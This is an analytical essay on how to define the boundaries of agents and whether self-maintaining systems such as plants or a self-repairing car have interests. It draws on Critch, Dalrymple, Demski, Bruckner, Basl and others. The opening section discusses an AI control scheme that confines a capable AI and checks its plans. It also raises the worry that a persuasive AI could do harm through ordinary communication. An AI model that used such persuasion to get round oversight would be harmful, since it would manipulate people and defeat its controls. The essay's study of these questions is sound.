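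Dalrymple's larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would keep a very capable AI system confined. Its operators would take from it only plans for limited tasks, after verifying that each plan meets certain safety conditions, including that it does not violate human boundaries. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the architecture relies on a hypothesis that a list of forbidden features, short enough for people to understand, would make humanity's survival highly probable. Dalrymple describes defending the boundaries of sentient beings as "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as specifying human values.

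In his version, an action pierces a boundary if it reduces the accuracy of a world model that leaves out direct influences across the boundary. He compares this model's errors with those of the best model that includes such influences. For the leaking cell, the difference is the one bit per step. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he applied the idea to a list of test cases from another reader.

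| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the senses in the normal way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must cover food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Sealing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk out into the street |
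| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advert | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted |
| Showing someone the advert | Maybe | It depends on how far the advert exceeds normal influence |

Most people would judge starving someone to be worse than distracting them, yet neither pierces the boundary. Dalrymple accepts this and would add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and breathable air, to the prohibitions. That is sensible, but food is on the list because people need it to live, and that judgement about their interests doesn't come from the boundary.

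Dalrymple points out an odd consequence of the concrete case. If the person is already a prisoner, more concrete adds no violation, because the model no longer predicts that they will leave. He also calls the advert a weak point of the whole approach. Persuasion enters through the eyes and ears, where information is supposed to enter, so an unusually persuasive AI system could do great harm without a leak. As one remedy, he suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

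Other commenters looked for harms that involve no intrusion. One imagined somebody who wants to hurt a man called Steve and secretly creates and torments minds that Steve would care about. Nothing reaches Steve, so no measure of infiltration could detect the harm. Extending his boundary to include whatever he cares about would cover the case, but then people's boundaries would overlap constantly, and almost any action would cross somebody's boundary.

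Neglect could be just as serious. A comment on the compilation describes an AI system that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. Lakin answered that if the system had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This may be a good moral argument, but it depends on a promise, and the people would starve whether or not the system had made one.

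Helping someone sometimes requires crossing their boundary. Dalrymple says his plan probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the blanket, though it could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he gives the example of a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery. Avoiding this would take what he calls "boundary protocols", under which people could consent to a crossing, as the paramecia do. He credits Critch with the idea but didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

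Both men say that boundaries cannot cover everything safety requires. The approach looks most promising against violence and confinement, where crossing the boundary is itself the harm.

### Following a grasshopper

All of this depends on knowing where each person's boundary is. In 2023 Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued that a Markov blanket cannot mark the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Lakin's summary, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, uses the example of a grasshopper that hops in one of two directions, depending on a stimulus.

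Suppose that each variable in a model describes one small region of space at one moment. A grasshopper starts in region 3 and then hops to region 2 or region 4. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that stays the same whichever way the grasshopper hops. If the blanket encloses both landing places, it always encloses some empty air, and if it encloses only one, it sometimes misses the grasshopper. A modeller could avoid this problem by starting with a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but Demski argued that the model would then already contain the agent that the blanket was supposed to identify.

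John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this rules out only blankets made of variables already in the network. The definition requires only statistical independence, so a blanket can consist of quantities calculated from those variables, such as the temperature at the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted the point and marked his post as no longer endorsed, and Lakin removed the summary from his own post.

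In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Wentworth called it "tricky" to handle expressions whose reference moves with the agent, and said he had no full answer ready. He also thought part of the objection still held, because choosing the right quantities seems to require knowing where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since one can know that temperature and light at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But he had another objection to Wentworth's solution: quantities calculated from many scattered variables may have no clear place in a network of causes and effects, and Critch needs causes to tell perceptions from actions.

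Critch's own definition can accommodate the grasshopper in principle. His four parts are functions of the whole state of the world, so the viscera can be "whatever is inside the grasshopper", and the grasshopper's position can be part of the environment, which its legs change. Someone still has to supply a function that finds the grasshopper in every possible state of the world, including states in which it has died or there are two. We can use the definition to test a proposed function by its leaks, but it doesn't provide a way to search for one.

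Lakin suggests that an AI system might find people's blankets by *causal discovery*, working out from data what influences what. He once asked a researcher who develops such methods whether the methods could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly".

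## Is there one correct boundary, or does it depend on the observer?

Even a reliable method for finding boundaries might find several in the same place. Each cell in an ant larva maintains its own membrane. The larva has its own skin, and it belongs to a colony whose workers feed it now and will need it to feed others later. The cell, the ant and the colony each have some claim to be a self-maintaining system.

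The choice of boundary changes which interests one ascribes. When an ant larva turns into an adult, a chemical signal causes many of its cells to destroy themselves and make way for new tissue. If we assume for now that lasting longer is good for a living system, the signal harms the cell, which would live longer without it, but helps the ant, which can't develop properly unless those cells die. In much the same way, dying to defend the nest harms a worker but helps the colony.

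These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different systems. But if investigators may draw a system's boundary wherever they like, perhaps they can also decide whether the system is an agent and what its goals are.

### Four choices behind one verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that someone has to make beforehand. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and claim that each condition requires such a choice.

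An agent needs a boundary, and there is often more than one reasonable place to put it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program's boundary can go around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. The choice changes some of the properties researchers use to describe the program, including which rule for choosing actions is best.

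An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it beats its wings. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not meet this condition. Abel and colleagues point to earlier work on finding agents in causal models, where the result depends on which variables the model includes. They claim that in some systems we would find an agent using one reasonable set of variables but not using another.

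Goals are harder still, because one can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal. One could describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers face a precise version of this problem when they try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. To exclude such answers, they have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

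Finally, an agent has to adapt. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs.

### Relative or arbitrary?

A verdict can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30, the passenger's speed relative to the ground is 31. Each frame has only one right answer. Anyone can convert one speed into the other, and everyone agrees on whether the passenger reaches the front of the carriage before the next station.

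Much of the argument fits this comparison. The person and the person with the stick are different systems, so we would expect them to have different properties. The two judgments about the program are also compatible, since the program responds to its inputs but doesn't learn from them.

Experiments can narrow down a system's possible goals. If someone turns the dial to 18°C, a working thermostat changes its behavior and a broken one doesn't. The hypothesis that a system's reward is always zero fits the result of any such test, but only because it predicts nothing. Scientists in every field reject theories that fit all possible data, and few take the existence of such theories as evidence that physical quantities, such as Jupiter's mass, depend on the observer.

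Frames are still less well defined for agency than for velocity. Physicists know which frames are allowed and how to convert between them, while Abel and colleagues leave the formal definition of a frame, the proof of their claim and the rules for choosing a frame to later work.

They also treat the boundary as something an observer draws. Supporters of the self-maintenance accounts would reply that a cell makes its membrane whether or not anyone is watching. That seems right, and it rules out many silly boundaries, but it leaves more than one, since the larva and its cells all maintain themselves.

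### Falling entropy and neglected causes

A football can start anywhere in a stadium and end up in the goal. Many starting states lead to a few final ones, so the entropy of the ball's position falls. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that goal-directed behaviour always involves such a fall, and that one can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, the information about the starting state is preserved in something that the observer has left out of the system.

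Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. If we consider only which chamber each of 100 molecules is in, the gas starts with 100 bits of entropy and has none once all the molecules are on the left. The gas behaves as if it had the goal of shrinking. But the demon's initially blank memory now records where the molecules came from. If the system includes the demon, its total entropy is still 100 bits, so there is no drop in entropy from which to infer a goal.

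Falling entropy is a poor guide to which part is the agent, though. The demon sorts the gas and the players move the ball, but the entropy that falls is the gas's and the ball's. Some goals also involve raising entropy, such as shuffling a new pack of cards from its known order into an unpredictable one. Samengo could answer that "shuffled" is a single final state if we describe the cards less precisely, but if we can choose descriptions that freely, almost any process would have a goal.

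She does recognise a limit on the observer's freedom. People ascribe purposes because doing so lets them predict things with little effort, and a bad ascription leads to bad predictions. If the demon sometimes stops working, anyone who believes that the gas wants to shrink will make wrong predictions during those periods.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli gives ignorance a larger role in *Agency in Physics* (2020), where he defines an agent as a system whose own physical causes are left out of an account. For example, a physicist can explain why a gas heats up when compressed without considering whether a person pushed a piston or the wind pushed the air down a mountainside. Either the person or the wind would count as the agent, because the explanation starts with the push and leaves out what caused it.

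In this wide sense, a meteorite is an agent in an account of the Moon's surface. Rovelli calls people *independent agents* because their inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. But then a person's status depends on what others know. If neuroscientists learned to reconstruct a woman's decisions, she would become what he calls an *internal agent*, like a computer that controls a door, even if she wanted the same things as before.

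Rovelli also works out what choosing requires physically. In his model, a warm body occasionally touches one of N parts of its cooler surroundings and heats it. Singling out one part generates log₂ N bits of information, and the flow of heat must produce at least that much entropy. To choose between two parts at 300 K, a body at 310 K must give up at least 8.9 × 10^-20 joules of heat, roughly the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP. The smaller the temperature difference, the more heat the choice takes, and at equal temperatures no choice is possible. This links choosing to being out of equilibrium, but a hot stone knocking at random against cold pebbles could meet the same condition.

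### Individuals that predict themselves

Other researchers look for a measure to rank the possible boundaries. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, imagine visitors to another planet who must find its individuals without knowing what life there is like. Looking for reproduction could mislead them, since in many ant species most workers never reproduce. Krakauer and colleagues propose that individuals are collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future.

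If S is a system's present state, E is the state of its environment and S′ is the system's next state, the total information about that next state splits into two terms:

I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S).

The term I(S; S′) measures how well the system's current state predicts its next state, and I(E; S′ | S) measures how much the environment's state improves that prediction, much like Critch's infiltration. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish *organismal*, *colonial* and *driven* individuals by how much they depend on their environment and how much information they inherit. On this view, individuality comes in degrees and individuals can contain other individuals, so an ant and its colony may both be individuals.

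*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) states the criterion more simply: a group of parts is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse.

Suppose two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, swap settings at every step. Neither switch's current setting predicts its own next setting, but together the two settings predict both next settings perfectly, which is 2 bits. With a third switch that changes at random, the group's settings predict only 2 of its 3 bits, so the criterion picks out the original pair.

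This result depends on scoring the *share* of the future that the group predicts. If the score is instead the total number of bits predicted, the random switch makes no difference, and adding a second, unconnected pair of switches raises the total to 4 bits. A search for the highest total would therefore merge unrelated systems, which can also happen in a search for agents by the viability value of their information.

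*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) explains that the investigator must also decide how far ahead to predict. Each switch returns to its original setting after two steps, so an investigator predicting two steps ahead can predict each switch perfectly from its current setting, without knowing the other's.

A rock scores high on this measure because rocks differ in shape and their shapes hardly change from one day to the next. The measure finds things that keep their distinguishing features over time, including many that aren't agents, and it doesn't indicate what any of them wants.

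Its results can also conflict with those of the self-maintenance accounts. *Community First Theory* (2026) reports on small groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. In the early phase, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, when there were eight cells, 27% had states that effectively determined their own futures. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. By this measure, cells gained and lost individuality within a single cycle, although presumably they all had working membranes throughout.

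Prediction alone can't separate identical copies, since each contains all the information in the other. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) studies this problem in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change state according to a fixed rule. He alters one copy and sees where the effects spread. If they never reach the other copy, he counts the two as separate individuals. He proves that, under one simple rule, a square pattern q squares wide splits into four such individuals by step q.

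Any test like this needs a threshold for how much information two individuals may share. Doubrovinski varies the threshold and counts a split as more definite if it persists over a wider range of thresholds. In his example the range grows roughly with q², so large patterns split much more clearly than small ones. This avoids having to choose a single threshold, but his measure of information relies on the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern, which no method can calculate in general.

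### Choosing the boundary by optimisation

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines the best boundary as the solution to an optimisation problem. A candidate system's parts must interact, so two unconnected pairs of switches do not count as one system. The environment may affect the interior only through the boundary. The system must also keep the internal distinctions its task requires, with as few unnecessary variables as possible. The agent is the remaining candidate that scores highest on two efficiencies.

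Fagan calls one of these efficiencies *intelligence* and defines it as

χ = W / I,

where W is the goal-directed work that the system brings about, and I is the information it irreversibly processes, in nats. The other, which he calls *consciousness* without meaning anything about experience, divides the goal-directed work by the information that the system preserves.

Ratios of useful work to information processed seem to favour small triggers. Suppose a woman presses a switch that starts a machine, and the machine does a million joules of useful work. With the boundary drawn around the switch, it processes perhaps one bit, or 0.693 nats, and scores about 1.4 million joules per nat. The woman's score is much lower, because the same work is divided by everything her brain processed while she decided. The switch therefore counts as a better agent than she does, unless one of the other requirements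 excludes it.

The investigator chooses the goal as well as the scale and the period. If the goal is to defend an ant nest, the best boundary may enclose the whole colony, and if it is to digest sugar, the best boundary may enclose part of one ant's gut. The method could therefore help an investigator find the system that pursues a given goal, but it can't reveal what a system wants, because the investigator has to specify the goal first.

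### When does a flock become an agent?

Supporters of the free energy principle can accept the cell, the ant and the colony all as agents, because Markov blankets can sit inside larger ones. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) apply this idea to 100 simulated birds on a grid, each facing one of four directions. Each bird uses its neighbours' headings to estimate which way to go, and acts to minimise its own free energy. Within a few steps, many birds face the same way. Maisto and colleagues count a group as a joint agent once it has its own Markov blanket, with some birds serving as its internal states and others as its sensory and active states.

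To find the blanket, the method links two birds if they shared a heading at least once during a chosen period, and gives the link more weight the more often they did. A standard calculation then assigns each bird a number. Birds with strongly positive numbers form one group, those with strongly negative numbers form another, and those with numbers near zero form the blanket between them.

This procedure doesn't test for statistical independence. The cut-off typically assigns the 10–20% of birds nearest zero to the blanket, so it would find a blanket even among birds flying at random. Two birds with random headings have an 82% chance of sharing a heading at least once in six steps, so most pairs would be linked even without a flock. The calculation also works equally well with all the signs reversed, so someone has to decide which group is the flock and which is its surroundings.

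In a second experiment, Maisto and colleagues tested how the flock responds to danger. In 500 runs, a predator appeared at step 5, when the birds were still disorganised, and again at step 35, when a large flock had formed. Birds that detected it turned in random directions, and the alarm spread to their neighbours. The birds' alignment fell sooner after the second appearance, which Maisto and colleagues take as a sign that information travels faster in a flock. But at step 5 the birds were still lining up, which could have masked the first effects of the alarm. The flock also broke up in both cases, so its response isn't evidence that it acts to preserve itself.

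Maisto and colleagues measured *synergy*, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. For example, if two coins always land the same way when it rains and differently when it is dry, you can tell the weather only by looking at both. They measured what each of the 4,950 pairs of birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. On average, single birds revealed almost nothing. After the predator's second appearance, pairs revealed more than chance would explain, even when the two birds were five squares apart, but not when they were seven squares apart.

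This is good evidence that information about the predator was spread across the birds. Calling that information the flock's *knowledge* goes further than the evidence, because the measurement doesn't show that anything in the flock compares the two birds and uses the result. Only individual birds have preferences in the model, so the simulation can't show whether the flock wants anything.

### Boundaries that move

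The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about the body's position and movement, mainly in the spinal cord. Clark replies that living things consist of many layers of blankets, that none is privileged in itself, and that which one matters depends on what someone wants to explain. A surgeon may care about the join between an artificial lens and the eye, but for most other purposes the lens is just part of how the patient sees.

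Boundaries also change over time. While a blind man uses a cane, he senses the pavement at its tip, but if he drops it, the cane becomes one more object for him to find. Hohwy objects that this produces two overlapping agents, one with the cane and one without. Clark answers that an agent is a continuing process that rebuilds its boundaries, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly.

This handles growth and learning well, but it needs a rule for which changes belong to the same process. When a bird eats a caterpillar, there is also a continuous path from the caterpillar's body to the bird's, yet nobody thinks the caterpillar has become a bird. Clark can distinguish this from metamorphosis by pointing to the genes that control metamorphosis. For canes and notebooks, he relies on learning, which makes some tools a regular part of how a person thinks and acts. But it is much less clear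 when a tool has become part of its user.

### When the levels disagree

Sometimes it makes little difference where we draw the boundary. Clark discusses an imaginary man called Otto, who has a poor memory and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Someone who burns the notebook injures Otto if it is part of him, and destroys something he badly needs if it isn't. He is worse off either way, so we can say he has an interest in keeping the notebook without deciding whether it is part of him.

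Cancer is different because a cell's interests can conflict with the body's. Maisto and colleagues mention a proposal that cancer may begin when cells stop communicating with their neighbours and pursue their own goals at the body's expense. If surviving is in a cell's interest, chemotherapy is bad for the tumour cells and good for the patient. Moving the boundary from the cell to the body therefore reverses the verdict, and none of these measures provides a way to combine the two verdicts. The patient may well be a better individual than the tumour cell by Krakauer and colleagues' standard, but that would mean only that the patient's present better predicts the patient's future.

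## Does a self-maintaining system have interests that others should weigh?

An argument from self-maintenance could establish that something has interests and still leave open whether those interests count morally. Chemotherapy kills living cells, for example, yet few people think an oncologist should weigh the tumour's interests against the patient's. Some would say tumour cells have no interests, while others might accept that the cells have interests but deny that anyone has to take them into account.

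Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, imagines someone leaving for a two-week holiday without finding anyone to water a houseplant called Petunia. One could make three claims about this case:

- Water is good for Petunia.
- Petunia is a *welfare subject*, which means that it has a good of its own, or interests, and that its life can go well or badly for it.
- Petunia's owner has a moral reason to get someone to water it.

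Someone can accept that water is good for Petunia without calling Petunia a welfare subject. Oil changes are good for a car engine, but most philosophers of well-being take this to mean only that they keep the engine useful to people. Calling Petunia a welfare subject requires the further premise that what is good for it doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. Even then, its owner has a moral reason to act only if welfare of Petunia's kind gives people such reasons. Biology can show that Petunia will die without water, but it doesn't establish either premise.

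### Does welfare require feeling?

Philosophers of well-being usually hold that only *sentient* beings, those with experiences that feel good or bad, can be welfare subjects. Peter Singer calls the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests". *Study Guide: Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* quotes his conclusion that sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". Bruckner traces the reasoning to Peter Railton, who argued that something can be good for a person only if that person could find it at least somewhat attractive. An engine can't find anything attractive, so on this view nothing is good for it in the relevant sense.

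Moore thinks this is the weakest part of Singer's case for taking animals seriously. Railton's principle concerns people, who can care about things, so it doesn't show that something unable to care has no good. Bruckner adds that people have an interest in the balance of their gut bacteria even if they have never thought about it. But Singer could reply that gut health is good for people because illness feels bad, so this example doesn't settle the matter.

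Even a system that feels may lack psychological interests. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, imagines a being that has the sensations we call painful but doesn't mind them. He argues that causing these sensations wouldn't harm it, because psychological interests also require attitudes, such as disliking an experience.

### Goals without feelings

*Biocentrists* hold that every living thing has a good of its own, whether or not it can feel. Paul Taylor, one of the best known, described each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that it pursues its own good in its own way. A tree grows towards the light and heals its wounds, so shade and acid are bad for it.

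Taylor did not think people owe trees anything just because trees have a good of their own. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) distinguishes a set of beliefs about the living world, an attitude of respect for nature, and a system of moral rules. The beliefs are supposed to make the attitude appropriate, and Taylor holds that people who adopt the attitude value each living thing as having inherent worth. Without the moral premise this attitude supplies, someone could accept everything he says about trees and still not see why their good should matter to anyone else.

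Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986, reissued 2011) rejects the idea that humans are superior to other living things, though it does not claim that plants and animals have moral rights. This equality makes the moral rules for conflicts between humans and other living things very important, since one course of antibiotics kills a great many bacteria for the sake of a single patient.

### Bruckner's middle position

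Bruckner thinks that requiring sentience excludes too much and that counting everything with a goal includes too much. He proposes that *autopoiesis* is enough to make something a welfare subject. By this he means that a thing sustains, maintains and renews itself in ways that respond and adapt to its surroundings. This is looser than Maturana and Varela's original idea, which required a network that makes its own components. One can set out his argument as follows:

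1. Humans and deer are welfare subjects.
2. Both keep themselves going by responding to some things, such as food and predators, while ignoring others, such as blowing leaves.
3. This activity makes it the case that things matter to them, and it determines which things do.
4. The activity explains why they are welfare subjects better than sentience or mere goal-directedness does.
5. So anything that maintains itself in this way is probably a welfare subject.

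Bruckner offers this as the best explanation of familiar cases, not as a proof, and extends it to plants. Bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places. A Venus flytrap closes only if something touches two of its triggers within 20 seconds, which saves it from wasting energy on false alarms. When kudu eat an acacia's leaves, the tree releases tannins that are poisonous to kudu, and neighbouring acacias release tannins before they are attacked. Bruckner concludes that wind, insects and kudu matter to these plants, but a chipmunk running past probably does not.

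A rock does nothing to maintain itself, so being shattered by a hammer doesn't matter to it. A heat-seeking missile and an engine with a speed governor each respond to one feature of their surroundings, but neither repairs or renews itself, so Bruckner also excludes them from the systems that have interests.

The claim that an organism's activity determines what matters to it is the most doubtful step. A moth may circle a lamp until it is exhausted, but that doesn't make the lamp good for the moth. Bruckner could answer that only responses that help an organism maintain itself count. But then survival, rather than the organism's responses, determines what is good for it. He would have to assume that survival is good for the moth, which the appeal to the moth's activity was meant to establish.

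Bruckner's best argument against requiring sentience concerns people who aren't sentient now, such as a patient in a coma. Most people think things can still go well or badly for her. Someone who requires sentience could say that it is enough to have been sentient in the past, to be likely to become sentient, or to belong to a kind that normally is. Bruckner replies that if people who currently lack sentience can still be welfare subjects, welfare subjects must have something else in common, and he suggests self-maintenance. This has some force, because self-maintenance would explain why the patient has interests now and a corpse, which was also sentient in the past, does not.

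Suppose two patients are in comas and their bodies maintain themselves equally well, but only one of them will ever wake up. Most people would think that the one who will wake up has far more to lose by dying. Her future experiences explain this difference, since self-maintenance is the same in both patients. Self-maintenance might still give both some interest in surviving, but it would be a small part of what is at stake for her.

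### The problem of scope

If having parts that serve a goal is enough to give something interests, machines seem to have interests too. A chef's knife, for example, has a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for cutting, and putting it in the dishwasher is "bad for" it. Philosophers call this the *problem of scope*. Many think it refutes the biocentrists' argument, but Basl accepts the consequence, arguing that if plants have interests because of their goals, then machines do too, including machines that aren't conscious.

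Taylor answered that a machine's goals are "derivative" while those of a living thing are "original". Basl distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that machines exist only because people have a use for them. But farmers also grow corn for human use, and a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned the field. The second is that one can't explain a machine's goals without mentioning somebody else's intentions. But a promotion still benefits someone whose parent had a large influence on their choice of career.

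Basing interests on natural selection doesn't work either, because an organism that scientists had designed from scratch would then have none. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012) proposes basing interests on self-maintenance instead, so that designed organisms have them and ordinary machines don't. *Against etiological function accounts of interests* (McShane, 2019) also rejects the evolutionary account.

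Self-maintenance, however, is also hard to limit to living things. García-Valdecasas argues that *autocatalysis*, in which chemicals speed up their own production, already meets the definition of autopoiesis without being alive. Bruckner's requirement of adaptive responses would probably exclude the simplest reactions, but it may not exclude the self-repairing trees of electrified beads described earlier. Bruckner stresses that plants respond to a wide variety of conditions, so he could say that the beads respond to too few, but he would then have to say how many are enough.

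### Moosavi's answer

Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, thinks that these attempts fail because they try to derive a value from facts about causes. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and is pinned there by the backwash it creates. The stick helps to keep itself in place, but staying there doesn't benefit it. Similarly, a heart keeps itself supplied with blood by pumping, but she argues that this doesn't make its survival good for anything unless one already assumes that survival is good. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, also questions whether biological organisation can ground norms that don't depend on an observer.

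Moosavi therefore starts with value. She argues that saying a part has a function already assumes that somebody or something benefits when it works. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping benefits the animal. A car can both carry passengers and pollute the air, but only carrying passengers is its function, because that is what people want it for. At least some functions of a tree's roots, however, benefit nothing outside the tree. She concludes that the tree itself must benefit, so it has a good of its own.

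This clarifies Taylor's distinction between original and derivative goals and explains why a sheep bred for its wool still has interests. Producing wool for people is a derivative goal, but the sheep's legs and heart would have functions even if nobody wanted the wool.

The argument is a weak way to find out what has interests, though. Someone who doubts that trees have interests can say that roots have functions only in a sense that describes what they do or why they evolved, without implying that anything benefits. Moosavi argues that philosophers can support her account of functions on independent grounds, but she accepts that her argument can't by itself establish which things have interests or what those interests are. It shows what people are committed to if they already describe organisms in this way.

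Moosavi's claim that organisms, unlike their parts, don't function for the benefit of anything else also has exceptions. A worker honeybee's sting benefits the colony, even though using it may kill the bee. Its gut and wings arguably benefit the colony too, since they keep the bee alive to work for the colony. By Moosavi's reasoning, the bee would then have no good of its own, because it would be part of a larger whole, as a heart is. It seems more plausible that both the bee and the colony benefit, but Moosavi would still need to show this.

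### What would the interest be in?

If a tree has interests, they might be limited to staying alive, or they might include living in a way that is good for a tree. A bonsai in a shallow pot can live for centuries. If its only interest is survival, it is doing very well, but if its interests also include growing to full size, its owner has harmed it by stunting it. The second view needs a standard for how such trees normally develop, and that standard has to come from the species, because the bonsai maintains its own small body well.

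Moosavi includes development and reproduction among an organism's ends, as well as self-maintenance. Bruckner leaves open whether theories of human well-being could apply to plants or whether plants need a theory of their own. For people, at least, well-being can't consist only of survival and the proper working of the body. Basl points out that someone who doesn't want children may choose sterilisation, which stops part of the body from doing what it evolved to do. He thinks the person's preferences rightly take precedence.

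Whether it could be good for a system to end also depends on what counts as good for it. A salmon that dies after spawning has harmed itself if survival is its only interest, but has done well if reproduction is also one of its interests. Death can also be good for people by sparing them pain, but this doesn't apply to anything that can't suffer.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, goes further and argues that self-preservation isn't the essence of agency. On his view, life's basic drive is towards variation, which he measures as entropy, and each organism is a temporary form of this drive. He likens holding on to one's own structure regardless of the consequences to cancer, and finds virtue in letting go. Letting go may be good advice for people, who can value things beyond their own survival. But burning a log also increases entropy, and nobody thinks that burning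 is good for the log. Neither Kiefer's physics nor the physics of self-maintenance shows that an organism benefits from the process it describes.

### How much would it count?

If Petunia is a welfare subject, people may have moral reasons to look after it. Critics think this leads to absurd results, such as that mowing a lawn would be a moral horror. Bruckner's first reply is that welfare doesn't always give people reasons to promote it. A successful robbery may be good for the robber, but nobody else has a reason to help, and someone who could easily prevent it probably should.

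He also argues that some moral reasons are very weak. A driver has a reason to brake for a mole, but a much stronger one to brake for a toddler. He considers the reasons to care for plants weaker still, drawing on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's view that benefits are worth much less to a subject that isn't conscious of them. Suppose someone spends their life trying to build a company worth $10 million, and it reaches that value only after they die. The achievement may still be good for them, but much less than if they had lived to see it.

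Bruckner and Singer disagree about whether Petunia has interests, but this makes little practical difference if, as Bradford holds, consciousness accounts for nearly all the weight that interests carry. Weak reasons could still add up, since a lawn contains a great many grass plants. Basl avoids this problem by holding that legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over interests that come only from a thing's goals. Moosavi objects that Basl doesn't explain why even a whim should outweigh interests of the second kind.

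### Programs and self-maintaining machines

An ordinary computer program does not maintain itself in the sense these accounts require. People supply its electricity and replace the disks and chips that fail, and the program makes none of the parts it runs on. So it gains no interests from self-maintenance, but this doesn't show that it has none. Bruckner claims only that self-maintenance is sufficient for welfare, and he allows that something sentient could be a welfare subject without it.

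Kiefer gives a different reason for denying that digital programs want or value anything. He argues that in a real agent, thermodynamic processes must directly carry out cognition. He calls this a strong form of *mortal computation*, in which the software can't be separated from its hardware and dies with it. A digital computer filters out small physical fluctuations so that each component registers a definite 0 or 1 and the same program can run on another machine. Kiefer thinks that fluctuations in brain cells, by contrast, affect the whole animal's beliefs and desires and help produce its actions. He compares a digital program to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire's own activity has nothing to do with the message.

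He uses this to explain why a digital agent may rewrite parts of its own code only in pursuit of the objective it already has, whereas people can gradually change their basic drives through habit or meditation. One could object that a programmer can let random noise alter a program's objectives. Kiefer accepts that using physical noise instead of software-generated random numbers would be a first step, but says this variability pervades the whole system in living things. He also thinks computers designed to use physical noise in their calculations already meet his condition on a small scale.

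Functionalists reject the starting point. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, such as how it responds to evidence and guides action, and that anything able to play that role counts. If simulated fluctuations had the same effects as real ones, a functionalist would see no reason to treat the two systems differently. Basl similarly argues that an artificial consciousness with capacities like ours would be our moral equal whatever its material, just as a similar alien would be. But he assumes that such a being exists and doesn't show that a digital computer could be one. Kiefer could agree with him about its moral status and still deny that any digital program has the required capacities.

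Even if Kiefer is right about wanting, his condition doesn't identify whose interests count. A fire is a minimal living thing in his broad sense of "life", and he accepts that plankton share the basic motivational structure that he thinks makes values possible. People would need a further reason to give moral weight to one such system and not another.

Basl doesn't think people have to settle these questions before using machines. He argued that nobody had any evidence that chess computers or IBM's Watson were conscious, or any way of knowing what these machines would like. In his view, people are excused for not giving a machine what they owe it if they can't possibly find out what that is. He thinks this excuse no longer holds once there is good reason to think a machine may be conscious and some idea of what its attitudes are.

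The hardest case for the self-maintenance accounts is a machine that secures its own power and repairs. Bruckner imagines Tessler, a self-driving car that isn't sentient. It drives to a charger when its battery runs low, warms the battery in cold weather to charge faster, and changes its own brake fluid. When it can't replace a broken part, it drives to a garage or calls a tow truck. Bruckner concludes that Tessler is a welfare subject. Tessler isn't autopoietic by Maturana and Varela's stricter standard, because it makes none of its own components.

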